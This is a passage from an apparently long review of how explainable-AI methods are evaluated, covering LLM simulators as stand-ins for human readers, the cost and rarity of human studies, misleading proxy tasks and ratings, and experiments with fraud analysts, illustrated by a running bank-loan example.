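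The task model had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that classified every text correctly would match the model's labels only about half the time.

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran more than 24,000 combinations of dataset, model, method and prompt for about $7. They compared five ways of finding concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, and two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced nearly the same ranking on a subset of the tests.

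When the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself instead of using the concepts, so they also ran the test with the names hidden ("surgeon" became "Class_0"). Explanations then clearly improved its score.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Some of the same researchers later investigated that suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the experiment with new task models, six datasets and four other simulators. They also tested two more kinds of explanation: importance scores for individual words, and free-form text written by a small language model. The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same.

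On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and the class names, with no explanations and none of the task model's answers. Classifying every text correctly would score only 0.5, so a simulator that reaches 0.7 must share at least 40% of the task model's mistakes. Presumably the simulators classified the texts themselves and often got the same difficult ones wrong.

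Film reviews gave the most direct evidence that simulators were doing the task themselves. Without explanations, all four simulators identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. They therefore agreed with the task model only about half the time, and explanations did not change that.

Across all the datasets, explanations did little to improve the simulators' scores. Three of the four simulators averaged between about 0.64 and 0.68 with or without them. Concepts generally added one to three points. Word scores gave a significant improvement for only one simulator, and free-form text did not significantly improve any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

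The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered the scores.

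Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task. They add that their results don't prove that simulators don't use explanations, since the explanations may contain little new information. The gains from explanations were clearest on hard tasks, such as separating anger from annoyance, which is consistent with simulators using explanations when they can't easily answer without them.

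Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method whose only "concepts" were the names of the classes. When the names were visible, the dummy method barely helped the simulator. When they were hidden, the simulator could use it to learn that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself. The dummy method then scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real method, although it contains no information about how the task model works.

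The best real method therefore gained about 11.6 points over no explanation, and some of that gain may also come from decoding the labels. A list such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals the hidden class almost as plainly as its name does. This also limits what a stable ranking can show, because a method whose words reveal the classes more clearly will tend to rank higher with every simulator.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

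- **Cases:** include extra cases in which the task model is wrong, because these separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task.
- **Baseline:** include a dummy explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real methods beat it.
- **Simulators:** use several, report their results separately and prefer the more capable ones.
- **Statistics:** repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
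- **Tasks:** choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from its training.

The bank could follow the first recommendation by choosing applicants for whom its model's decision would surprise an experienced lender, such as the well-paid surgeon who applied for six credit cards last month.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger or reasoning models might make better use of explanations. The simulators had also probably encountered the tasks in training. Neither study tested people, so the results don't show whether human readers would have learned more from the explanations.

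### What would validate a stand-in

Simulators still have advantages. They make it practical to test thousands of combinations, and anyone with the same model and prompts can repeat the test. A simulator also has no memory of its earlier attempt, so it can predict the same case with and without an explanation, and practice can't affect the result as it can with people. *ConSim* cites work by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions from language models tended to agree with those from human studies, but it acknowledges having no proof that people would rank its methods in the same order.

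*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers check simulations of human participants. Some ask raters to tell human responses from generated ones, some compare the two statistically, and some have experts judge whether the results look reasonable. These checks mostly measure how closely simulated responses resemble human ones. A stand-in for the reader of an explanation has to resemble people in a more specific way, because explanations that help people must also help it.

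A simulator can agree with people on the predicted answers without responding to explanations as they do. Suppose people and a simulator make identical yes-or-no predictions for 100 loan applications. After reading the bank's explanations, people change their predictions for ten applications, and the simulator changes its predictions for ten different ones. They still agree on 80 of the 100, even though no explanation changed both their predictions.

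Hase and colleagues came closest to the right comparison. Three of them took the simulator's place for 600 cases, which required 1,800 separate predictions. Each case then fell into one of three groups, depending on whether the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helped), did the reverse (misled), or made no difference:

| Effect on the simulator | People misled | No difference for people | People helped |
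|---|---|---|---|
| Misled (85 cases) | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No difference (356 cases) | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped (159 cases) | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The correlation between explanations' effects on the simulator and their effects on people was 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, only 50 (31%) also helped people. That is better than chance, since explanations helped people in 17.5% of all cases, but the agreement is too weak for the simulator to identify which individual explanations are useful. The comparison may understate the agreement, because a different researcher made each of the three predictions for a case, so some apparent effects of an explanation were differences between two researchers. Unlike the researchers, the simulator had also trained on the task model's answers.

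The LAS also depends on which model acts as the simulator. Human explanations on the sentence task scored 4.3 with T5, the language model behind these figures, but −1.1 with RoBERTa. More recent models don't necessarily match people more closely, since explanations helped Hong and Roth's automatic judges far more than their volunteers.

A proper validation would give people and the simulator the same cases and require both to guess every time. It would also include some explanations that should not help, such as a letter meant for a different applicant or one that states only the outcome. If the wrong applicant's letter improves the simulator's guesses but not people's, the simulator is using something that people don't.

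The researchers would then compare the gains, both for individual explanations and for whole methods. They would need a fair number of methods, because two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 6 chance of matching with three methods, but only 1 in 720 with six.

They also need to know how well people agree with one another. They could split the participants into two groups and correlate the gains that each explanation produced in each group. A simulator that reaches a correlation of 0.35 is nearly as good a guide as another group of people if the two groups correlate at 0.4, but a poor substitute if they correlate at 0.9. A good result would apply only to similar readers and explanations. A simulator that matched computer science students reading lists of words would need a new test before the bank used it in place of loan applicants reading letters.

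## What human checks cost and what they fail to measure

Validating a stand-in for human readers requires results from human readers, and those are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that 0.7% of papers report a human test, though the true share is probably higher. Experiments with people are expensive, and some measure the wrong thing.

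### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers and kept the 253 that also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Of these, 128 had a human evaluation, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

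The narrower search must have missed many experiments. Its word list doesn't include "study" or "participant", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 participants" doesn't match. The abstract of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) doesn't match either, although the paper's two online experiments had 285 participants after exclusions.

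*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, counting only those with a working AI model. If there were just 128 in all fields, healthcare would account for nearly two-thirds of them. The review's screening also allows a rough estimate for other fields. Of 274 healthcare papers that looked like user studies from the title and abstract, 82 (30%) qualified after a full reading. Another 967 papers passed the same first screening but concerned other subjects. If 30% of those also qualified, the total would be about 370, or 2% of Suh and colleagues' 18,254.

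The base of 18,254 papers is also too broad, because it includes papers by scientists who use explanation methods to study a natural process. Specialists can check those findings directly. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this but think such papers are a small minority, and add that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. The arithmetic is right, but they don't show that the error is no larger than tenfold.

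Other surveys started from smaller sets of papers. Suh and colleagues cite surveys by Miller and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz, and Nauta and colleagues, and van der Waa and colleagues cite one by Anjomshoae and colleagues:

| Survey | Papers examined | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | 0.7% |
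| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explaining reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 from a systematic review | 59% |

One in five is probably a better estimate for mainstream AI research than one in 140, because it doesn't depend on how authors word their abstracts. By either figure, most papers at those conferences include no evidence from users.

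The existing experiments often provide weak evidence. Of Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 don't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether participants found the output explainable.

### The price of detecting a small gain

Part of the reason is cost. Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4% with them. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a gain of that size is real. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is roughly

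$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the test's power). The answer is about 9,200.

Palod and colleagues paid up to $5 for eight judgements. At that price, two conditions would cost about $11,500 and need 2,300 people. The cost falls quickly if the researcher only needs to detect a larger gain:

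| True gain from 61.4% | Judgements per condition | Pay for two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,200 | $11,500 |
| 5 points | 1,440 | $1,800 |
| 10 points | 350 | $430 |

The bank should therefore decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having. If it would rewrite its letters only for an improvement of at least 10 points, the experiment is cheap.

Five dollars is the maximum pay, because it includes the full bonus. If 60% of answers were correct, average pay would be $4.20 and the total about $9,700. Easier judgements cost less. Buçinca and colleagues paid $5 for 24 decisions about food, and at that rate the same 18,400 judgements would cost about $3,800.

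Asking each person several questions can raise or lower these figures. If each person answers eight questions and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many judgements, or about 15,600 per condition, and the pay rises to nearly $20,000. But if each person answers half the questions with explanations and half without, a good guesser raises both scores and the difference between them stays the same. The study then needs only about 8,300 judgements per condition, and the total pay falls to a little over $10,000. This works only if the researcher varies the order and reading the explanations doesn't help people answer the questions without them.

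*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also had people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. It collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests of 16 or 32 items each, which is large for the field. Even if all the responses were independent and came from just two conditions, they would be enough to reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. The experiment divided them among several explanation methods, which made small gains even harder to detect.

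Besides paying for usable answers, a study may have to pay people whose answers it discards. Buçinca and colleagues excluded about 9% of their recruits for failing questions such as what colour the sky is, which would add a tenth to the cost if everyone were paid. Lage and colleagues lost more than half of their recruits.

Experts cost even more. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), professional fraud analysts needed about a minute per decision, including the extra time for difficult cases. At that pace, 18,400 decisions would take 320 hours, or nearly three full working weeks for each of three analysts. A loan officer reading a whole application would need longer per decision.

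The result also applies only to the model and explanations tested. If the bank replaced its model every three months and repeated the $11,500 test each time, it would spend $46,000 a year on pay.

A pilot can show whether the full experiment is worth running. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts were positive or negative. Explanations had substantially more room to improve people's performance on one task than on the other. The paper therefore suggests first testing a sample of people without explanations. If loan officers already catch nearly every mistaken refusal, explanations can't help them catch many more.

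### Predicting the model or making the decision

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from a proxy task, predicting a model's output, carry over to decisions. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained half its answers with four similar meals and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

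One group of 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. Another group judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
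| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction task would have concluded that both explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the one that showed similar meals. When people made the decision themselves, their preference reversed, and they were worse at noticing the AI's errors with the explanation they now preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

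The results suggest that people need to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can easily judge a meal without reading the explanation. This would apply to both rule-based and free-form explanations, although the experiment tested neither directly. Its ingredient lists resembled the conditions of a rule but didn't state a conclusion.

The best remedy is to have people make the real decision and to include enough cases where the AI is wrong. In this experiment, doing so revealed a 15-point difference that had not appeared in the prediction task. But how researchers observe people can also change the result. When 11 people did the same decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

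Prediction can still be a useful test. A woman whom the bank has refused a loan wants to know what it will do if she applies again, so she needs to predict the model. The loan officer has a different task, which is to decide whether the refusal was a mistake.

### Ratings that reward persuasion

Both rule-based and free-form explanations can get high ratings by being persuasive. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, people in the high-accuracy group who saw rules ended up more confident in their decisions than those who saw other explanations, but their average task score barely changed (2.27 before and 2.23 after). This is weak evidence because their confidence rose only slightly, from 3.88 to 4.07. The effect was much clearer with generated text, where Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy.

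*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers a possible reason. People who used its prototype welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The paper compares this to a placebo, where the presence of a reason raises trust whatever the reason is.

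Tone can also raise ratings. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a language model to decide on mortgage applications and explain its decisions. One stage of training rewarded readable and polite wording for consumers while keeping the decisions the same. Consumers then rated the explanations above those of the untrained model on qualities including clarity, fairness and trustworthiness. Politeness may explain some of that difference. Loan professionals also preferred the trained model's explanations, but their ratings don't show whether they would catch more of the model's mistakes.

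There is some evidence that scoring people's decisions instead of their opinions produces better explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people to tell AI-written texts from human ones. It trained a simulator on people's decisions, then used the simulator to train a language model to write more helpful explanations. With these explanations, people were right 63.8% of the time (95% range 62.2% to 65.3%). The improvement came mainly from recognising AI-written texts. With explanations from a model trained by the usual method, which rewards what people prefer, they recognised only 42% to 45% of the AI-written texts, no better than with no explanation.

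Training the simulator on human decisions gave better results than training it on a language model's decisions, probably because the language model could already recognise AI-written text. It was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, so its decisions were a poor substitute for those of a reader who needed help.

This evidence comes from only one task, and the remedy doesn't make explanations faithful. The bank could train a chatbot to write letters that help loan officers spot bad refusals, but the letters could still give reasons that the bank's model never used.

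### Invented tasks and substitute readers

The alien experiments gave the clearest measurements of what slows people down when they read rules. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on decisions made with AI, classes the alien tasks as artificial, along with counting jelly beans and predicting broken glass. Such tasks suit lay participants, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

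This problem mainly affects the evidence on rules. A loan officer might read a rule written in familiar terms faster than the alien experiments suggest, or ignore it because it contradicts her experience. Experiments on generated text have mostly used real questions, so their weakness is that readers may already know the answers.

The remedy is to run the same comparison with real terms, but the alien experiments can't show how much that would change the timings. Lai and colleagues suggest considering how tasks differ in risk, in subjectivity, in the expertise they require, and in whether the AI imitates human judgement or looks for patterns that people can't see. Predicting loan defaults is risky and involves looking for such patterns, so it is very different from recommending food to an alien.

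Participants, like tasks, can differ from those in real use. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 18 healthcare studies because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, giving the example of people without medical training evaluating breast cancer predictions. Van der Waa and colleagues deliberately recruited healthy people to play diabetes patients because real patients' experience with insulin could have distorted the results. That makes sense for testing whether people can follow a rule, but it doesn't show what patients would do with one.

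Using substitute readers can skew checks of both kinds of explanation. With rules, they may not know the terms experts use every day. With generated text, they may miss errors that experts notice, such as GPT-4o's misreadings of SHAP charts. This is a good reason to recruit the people who will receive the explanation, whether or not they are experts. For a letter to loan applicants, people who have applied for loans are better participants than loan officers.

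### People's explanations as the answer key

Many datasets contain explanations written by people, which researchers use as the correct answers when they score a model's explanations. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives several reasons why human explanations make a poor standard.

People explain different things depending on what researchers ask. For film reviews, one project asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. A model that perfectly matched one set of answers would fail on the other, although both are meant to show why a review is positive.

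People can also know an answer without being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain how. People are often wrong about their own reasoning, too. Tan cites research on admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. A loan officer's stated reasons for a refusal could be misleading in the same way.

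Even sound explanations leave things out. In one dataset, people explained why one sentence follows from another. In one example, they had to explain why a sentence about men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival. The explanation was "The men are attending the festival", which only repeats the conclusion.

This problem mostly affects free-form text. Tan distinguishes explanations that hint at a mechanism, passages that serve as evidence, and procedures that anyone can follow. One such procedure, a rule for finding married couples in news stories, checks whether "and his wife" appears between two names. A program can apply the rule and count its mistakes, so researchers can score it without comparing it to anyone else's explanation. Rules have the same problem only when researchers grade them against rules that experts wrote.

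Tan recommends that researchers publish the exact instructions they gave to the people who wrote the explanations. This makes the differences visible but doesn't establish which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare how well human explanations and the model's explanations help readers with the same task. Hase and colleagues did this with a simulator as the reader, and people's explanations did better on common-sense questions.

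### Fraud analysts at work

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts show how much a realistic setting can matter. An online retailer used a model to score purchases for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approved purchases with low scores, rejected those with high scores, and sent the uncertain cases to the analysts.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review real purchases from this system. The analysts saw the purchase details alone, then with the model's score, and finally with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that mattered most, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for tree-based models. To simplify the analysis, the researchers used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent and counted every mistake equally.

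Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more realistic. Only 15% of the purchases were now fraudulent, as in the retailer's data. The analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers also measured mistakes in money. By their estimates, blocking an honest purchase costs 80% of its price, approving a fraud costs three times its price, and an honest sale is worth four times its price once future custom is included. The share of possible revenue lost is then

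$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}},$$

where PDR stands for percent dollar regret, $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total price of the honest purchases that analysts blocked, $V_{\text{missed}}$ that of the frauds they approved, and $V_{\text{honest}}$ that of all the honest purchases.

Two extra conditions served as placebos. One explained the score with randomly picked features, and the other with obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

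| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
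| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the earlier, simplified experiment, the score made analysts less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the later, more realistic experiment, the score made analysts more accurate and explanations did not improve accuracy further. Analysts in both experiments were slowest when they saw only the details, and in the later one they were slower with explanations than with the score alone.

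Accuracy was a misleading measure in the realistic setting. Analysts shown LIME explanations had the highest accuracy in the table but also lost the most revenue, although the differences from analysts shown only the score were not significant. An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If frauds and honest purchases had the same average price, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue.

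The results with placebo explanations, which were random or irrelevant, show why ratings are weak evidence here. Analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of up to 36% with a real explanation. They also rated the information much lower when the explanation was a placebo, but they decided about equally well with real and placebo explanations.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 500 purchases per condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 5 points. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and 38% with SHAP, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance. The conditions also ran one after another, and the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one reversed the earlier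 result.

Both experiments tested lists of important features, so they don't show whether a rule or a free-form paragraph would have helped. The bank could test this with the same design. It would give its loan officers real applications with the usual share of refusals, include some letters whose reasons have nothing to do with the case, and count the money lost through wrong decisions.
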